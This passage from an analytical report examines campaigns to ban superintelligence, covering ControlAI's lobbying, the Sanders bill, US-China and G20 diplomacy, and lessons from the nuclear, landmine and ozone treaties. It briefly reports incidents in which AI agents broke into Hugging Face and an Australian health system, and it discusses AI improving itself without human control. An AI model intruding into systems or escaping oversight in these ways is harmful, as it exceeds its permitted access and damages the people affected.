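The evidence that support spreads from one parliament to another comes mainly from ControlAI itself. In a forum discussion, Miotti says the more lawmakers back the campaign in one major country, the "(slightly) easier" it becomes to win over lawmakers in another. When ControlAI began in Britain, it had no supporters in Parliament, but in Canada, Germany and the United States it could say that dozens of British politicians had already signed.

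The pace of briefings fits his claim. In Britain, about three people gave some 140 introductory briefings in around 17 months, or fewer than three per person per month. In early 2026, one employee in Canada and one in Germany raised the total number of lawmakers briefed there from about 50 to more than 100 in two months, or about 12 per person per month. But by then ControlAI had rehearsed its briefing many times, and some meetings may have included several lawmakers. It is also impossible to tell from a count of meetings whether the British names persuaded anybody.

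Nobody has yet tested the final step, in which enough concerned governments negotiate a prohibition. The United States, China and Britain are conducting diplomacy on AI, but their leaders have been discussing alerts, testing and general principles rather than a prohibition.

### Statements signed by prominent people

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. More than 800 people had signed at the launch, and the total passed 100,000 within a few months.

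The range of signatories is more impressive than the total, since signing a statement online takes only a minute. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, chief strategist in President Trump's first term. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but they were not among the signatories at the launch of this one, which called for a halt to building superintelligence.

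A month earlier, the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa had announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, and on a way to enforce these limits. The organisers gave examples, such as AI that copies itself without permission or controls nuclear weapons, but left the choice to governments. Leaving the choice open helped people with different fears sign the same text, as the 2023 statement had. At the start of December 2026, governments had no such agreement, and the next summit where a major group of them might sign one was almost a year away.

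### ControlAI in Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI's Canadian supporters want Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. This goes further than ControlAI's original statement, whose British signatories asked only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. The Canadian signatories include three Liberal MPs, four Conservatives, an independent and seven senators. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, which campaigns for Quebec's independence.

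A Canadian politician doesn't risk much by signing, because none of the leading AI companies is Canadian and the prohibition would mostly stop work in other countries. The statement is still some evidence for ControlAI's theory, because politicians who disagree about Quebec, oil and taxes were willing to sign a request for a ban.

Miotti also says ControlAI's work led to a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. He names as witnesses Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, David Krueger, and three people from ControlAI's side. All of them campaign or warn about the danger. He says there were others, so sceptics may have testified too, but a committee that heard mainly from these witnesses would have learned little about why many researchers disagree.

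ControlAI has reported less from Germany and the United States. Miotti combines the German briefings with the Canadian ones and does not say how many German politicians support the campaign. By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 90 US congressional offices. It counts offices rather than members, so many of the meetings were probably with aides. More than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used its website to send lawmakers over 160,000 messages. Opponents and companies with other interests also lobby Congress. Miotti cites a figure of nearly $130 million paid to Washington lobbyists for work related to AI in 2025.

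### Sanders and Bannon on the same stage

On 15 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other to nearly 300 people in a Washington ballroom. The Future of Life Institute organised the event, the Pro-Human Assembly, around 33 principles it had published in March. These include keeping humans in charge of AI and holding companies responsible for the harm it does. Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* lists other speakers who seldom share a platform, including the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Chip Roy, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco.

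Sanders and Bannon agreed that AI is dangerous and that its owners have too much power. They offered no joint programme, and WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) found little sign that they agreed on how to regulate it. The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment* gives the fullest account of their differences over China.

| Question | Sanders | Bannon |
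|---|---|---|
| Who should act? | Congress, by passing a law | The president, by executive action |
| What should happen to AI companies? | A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Curbs, because companies should not have "carte blanche" |
| What about China? | A treaty to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | A "quarantine", with no Chinese access to advanced chips, American AI laboratories or American capital markets |
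| Why do companies ask for safety rules? | Their leaders admit they are losing control, but voluntary standards are not enough | They want a cartel that protects them from competitors |

Both men compared the situation to the Cold War. Sanders recalled Ronald Reagan's arms agreements with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Bannon recalled the containment of the Soviet Union. The United States did both, so the two positions on China are not strictly incompatible. But if the United States expels Chinese citizens from its laboratories, the Chinese government may be less willing to let American inspectors into its own.

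The assembly shows that people on the left and right will warn about AI at the same event. Their support for the same bill would have been better evidence of a coalition. Sanders introduced a bill eight days later, but *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) describes it as a project of progressives in Congress, who see it as a priority for possible Democratic presidential candidates.

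### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day. It may not have been the first such bill, since *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) had reported on 8 September that bills in both the United States and Britain sought a ban.

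According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the House version would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI, and permanently ban superintelligence.

The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold the head of the new department would adjust each year. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful calculations a second, 10,000 chips would need about a month to do that many. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about twice that amount to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the bill would affect systems people already use. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune any system above the threshold, or deploy one they had not yet released.

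The bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Either condition is enough, so the ban is broader than the one in the Data for Progress poll, at least as Common Dreams described it. The bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. People who recklessly broke some of its rules could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* adds that the government could break up companies that violated the law.

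Officials can check a threshold based on computing power before training begins, by looking at how many chips a company has and how long it plans to run them. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations, so a fixed limit would slowly let more capable systems through. The annual adjustment could correct for this if the official responsible wanted to lower the threshold.

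TechRadar points out a harder problem with the permanent ban. Computers have long exceeded people at particular tasks, and regulators would have to decide when a system had surpassed people at enough tasks to be illegal. The alternative condition, an ability to destroy or disempower humanity, is closer to what campaigners fear, but there is no agreed way to test for it.

The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had set the safety rules, with no fixed end date. A government that disliked AI could prolong it by hiring slowly, and one that liked AI could adopt weak rules within weeks. According to The Standard, the pause would also stop companies from modifying systems already in use. This might prevent them from retraining a system to fix a dangerous fault, unless the final text made an exception.

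### Sanders's emergency speech and the bill's prospects

On 2 December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Only the president can formally declare one, so his declaration had no legal effect, and no vote followed. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Sanders's bill had not moved since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee in September. The House had sent its version to the Oversight Committee.

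Sanders made the extinction argument alongside many others. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that he warned about jobs, privacy, children and democracy as well as "the very future existence of the human race". Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* lists his evidence, including warnings from Hinton and Bengio, a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in Britain, and an Australian announcement that an OpenAI agent had hacked into the country's health system. He also cited recent failures in air travel, banking and email, although reports of the speech do not show that AI caused them.

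He also told senators that voters had backed limits on data centres in 46 of 47 local votes, a slightly later count than the 40 of 41 reported after the election. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, quotes him calling this "an unmistakable message". The votes show clear opposition to data centres, but that opposition is only loosely connected to fear of AI.

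The bill will expire with the current Congress, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of its original sponsors, wants it at the top of the party's agenda from the first day. Sanders expects to chair the Senate's health and labour committee, where he can hold hearings, but the bill went to a different committee last time. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and if the president vetoed this one, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. A version that only Democrats support can't become law before the next presidential election unless Trump changes his mind.

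### What the American and Chinese governments say

Trump has repeatedly rejected an AI slowdown. Two days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for one, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He later wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he conceded that AI has some bad elements that need careful handling, but opposed any global regulation that might restrain it (Interfax-Ukraine, *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*).

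His administration prefers voluntary promises at home. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met six companies on 3 December to set dates for carrying out a White House accord. The companies agreed that by the end of the year they would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of their models, and that by 31 January they would have minimum internal standards. Outsiders will be able to see whether the companies meet at least some of these deadlines, but the accord does not limit what the companies may build.

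*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries also agreed in September to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name may mislead campaigners, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general; he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. The two governments have therefore not necessarily agreed to discuss systems that surpass people.

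The dialogue has modest aims. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That would go further than Xi Jinping's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump was vaguer, saying that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions (*Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping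 între patru ochi*, a Romanian report citing Reuters).

China's public position sounds closer to the campaigners'. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not report that he offered to slow Chinese development. Three days before the meeting, the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Beijing could easily see an American call for a joint slowdown as another attempt to preserve an American lead.

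### Burnham's compact and the United Nations

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had announced by 22 September that he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a global deal on AI, with Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that the world was close to a tipping point at which AI could improve itself with little or no human involvement.

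He relied on a letter from the government's AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's main conclusion, that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute said it remained highly uncertain, and warned that there is no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

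Burnham wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives its four principles:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

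None of these is a ban, a pause or a limit on computing power. Taken literally, though, the demand that people always be able to step in would rule out any superintelligence that nobody knows how to control. A government that signs the compact could therefore argue for a prohibition, or argue that its own companies already comply.

IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the summit to 27–28 November 2027. That is more than 14 months after Hinton told reporters that Congress had perhaps a year to act. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait that long, and the institute plans to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami this December. The G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block any text he considers global regulation.

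In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which include countries outside the G20. The panel assesses evidence without recommending policies, and its remit excludes military uses of AI. The dialogue lets every member state speak, but it cannot bind any of them. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. The two bodies can help governments reach a shared view of the evidence, which Miotti's theory requires, but governments would have to negotiate a prohibition separately.

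### What supporters would actually ban

People who support a ban on superintelligence can disagree about what it would forbid and when it would end. By late 2026, even AI companies were proposing limits. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei said Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, and called for laws on testing, auditing and independent evaluators. Amodei said smaller-scale research was continuing, although Common Dreams described the delay as a halt to Anthropic's most advanced work. Hours after his announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

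| Proposal | What it would restrict | When the restriction would end |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and advanced AI during the pause | Never for superintelligence; for other AI, when the new department is staffed and has set rules |
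| ControlAI's Canadian statement | Developing superintelligence anywhere | Not stated |
| Anthropic's delay | Training one company's next flagship model | January 2027, or later if safety work falls behind |
| OpenAI's proposal | How much more intelligent than people an AI may be | The limit would rise as safety techniques improved |

OpenAI's proposal is nearly the opposite of a ban, because it assumes that companies will build superintelligence and deals with how fast they should go. Supporters of a ban also disagree about whether it should be permanent, as Sanders wants. Miotti says it is unclear whether humanity should ever build superintelligence, even with institutions capable of handling it, but that a worldwide ban would have to come first.

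Campaigners can reply that their supporters don't yet need to agree on whether a ban should still be in force in the 2040s. Everyone who wants a prohibition, permanent or not, wants companies to stop now, and negotiators normally settle definitions and review dates after they have agreed to negotiate. This is a good answer to the disagreement about when a ban should end, but a weaker one to the disagreement about what superintelligence is, because whose work becomes illegal on the first day depends on the definition. A signatory who imagines a machine that could overthrow governments may be surprised if the law also covers chatbots released the following year.

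### Whether the coalition can reach beyond the West

ControlAI works in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, and plans to expand to the rest of the G7, which would add France, Italy and Japan. That would still leave out China, India, and all of Africa and Latin America. The most prominent supporters of the open statements are also mostly Western.

A small group of rich countries has unusual influence over AI. American companies design most of the leading chips, and a Taiwanese company makes them, relying on machines from the Netherlands and Japan. An agreement among those places could restrict the supply of computing power almost everywhere. But it would push China to make more of its own chips, and countries outside the group could reasonably see it as a cartel of those already ahead.

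Another reply is that Chinese scientists have agreed with Western colleagues on limits for AI before. In Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese researchers, including Andrew Yao, winner of the highest prize in computer science, agreed with Hinton and Bengio that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Recursive self-improvement, the danger Burnham described in November 2026, would break that rule.

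However, ControlAI's method depends on politicians who can publicly ask their government to do something it has not decided to do. Members of China's legislature have very little freedom to do that, so campaigners can't build support in China by collecting legislators' signatures one by one. If anyone persuades China's leaders, it will probably be Chinese scientists with access to officials, or foreign governments. Support from Canadian or German politicians could help only indirectly, by giving their governments a reason to raise the subject with China.

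### Whether rivals would stop too

American politicians most often object that China would not reciprocate. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because he thought the United States would lose the race. As The Standard describes it, the Sanders bill would impose its pause without waiting for China to do the same, so it is open to this objection in a way that a treaty would not be.

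Sanders replies that the president should also negotiate a treaty. Training the largest systems takes thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town, which is hard to hide from satellites and inspectors, so each country could check on the other to some extent. The "trust but verify" regime in the Canadian statement is based on this idea. Such checks would work less well if researchers learned to build dangerous systems with much less computing power.

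Supporters of an agreement can also tell people who doubt China would ever join one that winning the race would not protect Americans from a system nobody can control. But this persuades only people who already accept the argument about losing control. Johnson could answer that a 10% risk of disaster from an American system is better than certain defeat by a Chinese one. The disagreement about reciprocity is therefore partly about the size of the risk.

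The Shenzhen talks slightly weaken the claim that cooperation with China is impossible. The two governments are competing over chips while setting up a channel to warn each other about dangerous incidents. If they use the channel honestly, each will have some reason to believe the other's reports. But a country gives up much less by sharing a warning than by forgoing a technology it hopes will make it richer and stronger.

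### Conflicts that a broad coalition can hide

The speakers at the Pro-Human Assembly had different reasons for wanting curbs on AI. Weingarten represents teachers, Cordileone leads a Catholic archdiocese, and Bannon wants to keep Chinese citizens out of American laboratories. They can all sign a declaration that humans should stay in charge, but some would probably not support a law that paid for retraining workers, restricted immigration, or gave a new federal department power over companies.

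Politicians can also satisfy part of the coalition without addressing superintelligence. WKAR reported that on the day of the assembly, the House was preparing to vote on a bill to protect households from higher electricity bills caused by data centres. Legislators who supported it could tell worried voters that they had acted on AI.

Sanders has tied the ban to a wider economic programme. In 2025 his office warned that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, and in 2026 he proposed paying each American $1,000 a year from a public stake in AI companies. Those ideas may attract voters who have never thought about extinction. They also make it easier for Republicans to treat the ban as part of a socialist agenda, which could divide support along party lines, as happened with climate change.

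ControlAI tries to avoid this by speaking only about superintelligence. Asked whether a successful coalition might strengthen people who want to ban other technologies too, Miotti agreed that it could and said this would be a bad outcome, though better than extinction. He says ControlAI keeps its message narrow partly for that reason. A critic in the same discussion accused its leaders of "strategic conflation" about existential risk. Miotti replied that they had discussed extinction openly for years, and that more than 130 lawmakers had publicly backed campaigns that mention it. The public record supports his claim that the message was open, but it doesn't show how each lawmaker understood it.

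Laws rarely pass with only one kind of supporter, which is the best argument for a broad coalition. People who want to protect jobs and people who want to prevent extinction could both vote for a pause, even if they disagree about everything else. Such a coalition can be strong enough to stop something, but it is less suited to running a regulator for decades, because its members would have to agree on whom to appoint, what to permit and how to deal with China.

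### What outreach caused and what incidents caused

Some of the coalition existed before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the break-in can't explain that support. The Statement on Superintelligence was already nine months old. More than 100 British lawmakers had signed ControlAI's statement by the end of 2025, the first Canadian hearings that Miotti lists took place that December, and the Canadian statement had its signatories by June 2026.

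Most of the action by governments and companies came afterwards. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July. In his warning he cited the AI Security Institute's letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that had apparently used AI. He also said Britain's cyber security agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Reports of his evidence to MPs do not mention ControlAI or its signatories. Sanders's speech in December also relied heavily on recent incidents, but he had been campaigning on AI for more than a year and had listened to Hinton and Tegmark, which also influenced the speech.

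Incidents probably made politicians pay attention, and earlier outreach probably affected what some of them then proposed. British campaigners had a bill ready for an MP to adopt, and the Future of Life Institute could hold a ballroom event with speakers from both parties within days of company insiders' warnings. But several governments chose measures that campaigners had not prioritized, such as incident alerts, audits and technical standards. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought in September that significant safety laws or global cooperation were unlikely before a major incident.

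ControlAI's expansion could help separate the effect of its briefings from the effect of the news. News of an incident reaches every G7 country at about the same time, but the group's briefings begin at different times. Researchers could count how often legislators in France, Italy and Japan mention loss of control before ControlAI arrives, and compare the trend with Canada's and Germany's. For a better test, ControlAI could list legislators in each new country and randomly choose half to approach first. If those legislators were no more likely than the others to raise the subject or support a ban six months later, the news would account for most of the effect.

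## What past campaigns on other global dangers achieved

No campaign about superintelligence has run its course, so nobody can yet judge its methods by their results. Campaigns against nuclear weapons, landmines and ozone-destroying chemicals began decades ago, and historians know roughly what became of them. Four things help explain why their results differed: whom campaigners had to persuade, how visible the harm was, whether anyone could check compliance, and what countries stood to lose by giving up the technology.

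### The nuclear freeze

In 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American defence analyst, presented her Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race to a meeting of peace activists. In it she asked the United States and the Soviet Union for an "immediate, mutual freeze" on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, as quoted in *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement*. Both countries could have kept the weapons they already had, and the demand was simple enough to explain in one sentence.

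The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, describes how the idea won over nearly all American peace groups, mainstream churches, professional bodies and unions, and then the Democratic Party's presidential platform. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York in June 1982. By then as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze in polls, though about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one, according to Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'*

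The two countries never adopted the freeze. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution for it in May 1983 and voted later that month to fund a new missile, the MX. In 1984 President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 59% of the vote and 49 of the 50 states. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than 50 studies, puts public support for a mutual freeze at 77%. If voters shared the wider public's views, at least 36% of them wanted a freeze and still voted for Reagan.

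### What viewers took from "The Day After"

On 20 November 1983 the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest. Overpeck puts the audience at about 100 million. Nuclear freeze groups organised viewing parties, hoping to win recruits, while conservatives predicted hysteria. Counsellors staffed hotlines for distraught viewers, but few people called.

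*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports telephone surveys of random samples of Americans, taken before and after the broadcast that same evening. The film did not transform views of nuclear war or armaments. The one surprising change was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan. Because the surveys were only hours apart, other news had little time to affect the answers, but the first survey followed weeks of publicity about the film. People in the later sample may also have seen ABC's interview with Secretary of State George Shultz, which came immediately after the film. He said the government kept nuclear weapons to make sure that nobody used them.

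Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed people in their homes two weeks before the nuclear war film *The Day After* aired and questioned them again afterwards. People then thought more about nuclear war, rated their chances of surviving one lower and had less desire to survive it. They also felt less able to affect events, yet they were more likely to say they would do something against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film. Many of the changes appeared among people who had not seen it, so the publicity must have caused some of them.

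Fiske's review covers more than a dozen studies of the film, including earlier papers by Schofield and Pavelchak. None found a change in the nuclear policies people wanted. She also reports essentially no effect on how likely people thought nuclear war was or how much political influence they felt they had. The 1989 results conflict with hers on both points, but hers deserve more weight because they draw on more studies. The studies agree that the film made people think about nuclear war, though Fiske found that this faded within several weeks. Viewers who contacted antinuclear groups mostly wanted information.

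Support for a freeze had little room to rise, and the film did not discuss policy. People also interpreted it to fit opinions they already held. Overpeck describes a news programme in which a family that favoured deterrence called the film propaganda, while one that favoured disarmament called it a slap in the face to the complacent. Opinion of the United Nations also barely changed after a later series, *Amerika*, even though it showed Soviet occupiers of the United States travelling under a UN flag. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987) reports that 49% of a sample thought the UN was doing a good job before the series, and 50% did afterwards.

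Fiske focused on why most people did nothing about the danger of nuclear war. In a Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three, and most Americans did not expect to survive such a war. Yet they seldom worried about it, wrote to a politician or signed a petition. The few who acted thought about the danger often and believed that citizens could prevent it, but they were not much more opposed to nuclear weapons than everyone else. American voters who expect AI to cause extinction but rank other issues higher closely resemble the average citizen Fiske described. If she is right, those voters need another warning less than they need a reason to think their actions would matter.

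### Whether the movement changed policy

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy all their medium-range land-based missiles, and in 1991 to cut their long-range arsenals. Historians disagree about how much anti-nuclear protesters influenced these agreements.

George H. W. Bush claimed in 1992 that the government had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd" and won through strength, and the historian John Lewis Gaddis has argued something similar. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* counters that Mikhail Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied that American weapons had intimidated them. Wittner also interviewed officials from the Reagan years and concluded that they did listen to critics of the arms race. Both groups had a stake in their accounts, since Gorbachev did not want to look as if he had given in to threats, and retired officials may like to remember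 themselves as open-minded.

By spring 1982, the nuclear freeze campaign worried the White House enough that it set up an interdepartmental group to counter the campaign's influence on public opinion. That shows the campaign had political influence, although a government can take its critics seriously and change only what it says. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* dates the first sign of an effect on policy to early 1981, when West European leaders pressed a divided administration to resume talks on medium-range missiles. Those leaders faced large protests at home. In November 1981, Reagan proposed that both sides give up such missiles entirely, an offer some of his advisers liked because they expected Moscow to refuse it. Gorbachev eventually accepted a version of it.

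This sequence supports Wittner, but it suggests that Europeans protesting against missiles in their own countries deserve more of the credit than the American freeze campaign, which peaked later. The record seems to fit a middle view best, in which the protests made it politically damaging for Reagan to talk about winning a nuclear war and gave him a reason to negotiate, but the treaty also required a Soviet leader who wanted one.

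The film may have influenced Reagan more than any other viewer. He watched it at Camp David a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *'The Day After'*, counts the film among the events of that autumn that led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Overpeck sees no immediate effect on foreign policy, since Reagan still insisted on putting new missiles in Europe. That autumn the Soviets also shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet commanders nearly mistook a NATO exercise for an attack, so nobody can isolate the film's effect.

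### Landmines

Six charities founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Its members showed diplomats photographs of children who had lost legs, and brought survivors to meet them. The campaign bypassed the major powers by avoiding the UN disarmament talks, where any country could block a text. In 1996 Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban on antipersonnel mines among themselves, and 122 of them signed the treaty in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign.

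The ban seems to have influenced some countries that had not joined it. The United States used almost no antipersonnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War and became the largest donor to mine clearance. The treaty was not the only cause, because Congress had already stopped exports in 1992. Manufacturing also shrank. More than 50 countries once made these mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 15 countries outside the treaty that still make them or keep the option to, and only five of those appear to be actively producing or developing them.

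This restraint weakened when countries outside the treaty went to war or feared it. Russia has laid mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) records that the United States sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports that the Trump administration then reversed earlier American limits. It also reports that American forces may have scattered antivehicle mines, which the treaty does not cover, in Iran in March 2026.

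Members have also begun to leave the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025, the first withdrawals in its history. All five face a threat from neighbouring Russia, which never joined. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Ukraine declared its obligations suspended during the war, which the treaty does not allow. The treaty still has 162 members, including Lebanon, which joined in the middle of a conflict.

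Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025. Half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the land mine treaty, according to Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The treaty has probably protected many people in countries that obey it, but it could not protect people whose governments refused to sign.

### The ban on nuclear weapons

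The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons tried the same method on a much harder target. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty that prohibits developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. According to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, it also forbids members to host another country's weapons or help with any prohibited activity. No country with nuclear weapons took part in the negotiations, and the United States, Britain and France announced on the day of the vote that they did not intend ever to join.

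The nuclear weapons ban treaty's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged more countries to ratify the treaty (allAfrica (2026)). It has 75 members and another 26 signatories, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor. In April, RTTNews' *Number Of Nuclear Warheads On The Rise, UN Chief Warns* (2026) reported that the number was rising for the first time in decades.

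There is no sign that the ban led any nuclear power to give up a warhead. American and Russian decisions had cut the world's arsenals by about four-fifths from their 1986 peak before the treaty existed. Supporters answer that a ban works slowly, by making the weapons shameful. Some pension funds have sold their shares in companies that make them, though this is a small effect given the size of the arsenals. The list of 75 governments includes none of those whose consent matters most, so it can make a global agreement look closer than it is.

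### Ozone

Campaigners on AI would most like to repeat the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to cut the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift upwards and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays, and the US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Progress then slowed because CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators than in spray cans.

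In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Newspapers printed satellite images of the ozone hole, and many people already feared skin cancer. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, which at first required only a 50% cut. Governments agreed to a complete phase-out in 1990, after scientists had confirmed the cause and while companies were developing substitutes.

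The American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had fought regulation for years but supported international limits in 1986. It expected further rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face them too. It was also well placed to sell the replacements, and CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales. The economist Scott Barrett has pointed out that, by the American government's estimates, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had.

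Other countries had good reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, and from 1990 rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. Every country in the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty. Cheating was hard to hide because CFCs stay in the air for decades. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

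Public alarm about the ozone layer mattered most at the start, when consumers boycotted spray cans. By the time countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol, scientists, diplomats and a few companies were doing most of the persuading.

### How superintelligence compares

| Campaign | Whom campaigners had to persuade | How visible the harm was | How others could check compliance | What giving it up cost |
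|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze | American and Soviet leaders | Hiroshima and decades of test explosions | Satellites could count missile launchers, but factories were harder to watch | New weapons only |
| Landmine ban | Many small and middle-sized countries | Survivors with missing limbs | Members' own reports and independent monitors | Little, unless invasion seemed likely |
| Nuclear weapons ban | The nuclear powers and their allies | The same as for the freeze | No agreed way to verify that an arsenal is gone | Nothing for most members, the whole deterrent for nuclear powers |
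| Montreal Protocol | A few producing countries and companies | The ozone hole and skin cancer | Factory records and air samples | Modest, and falling as substitutes arrived |
| Superintelligence | The American and Chinese governments and a few companies | The feared harm has not happened | Large data centres are visible, but dangerous abilities may not be | Unknown, possibly very large |

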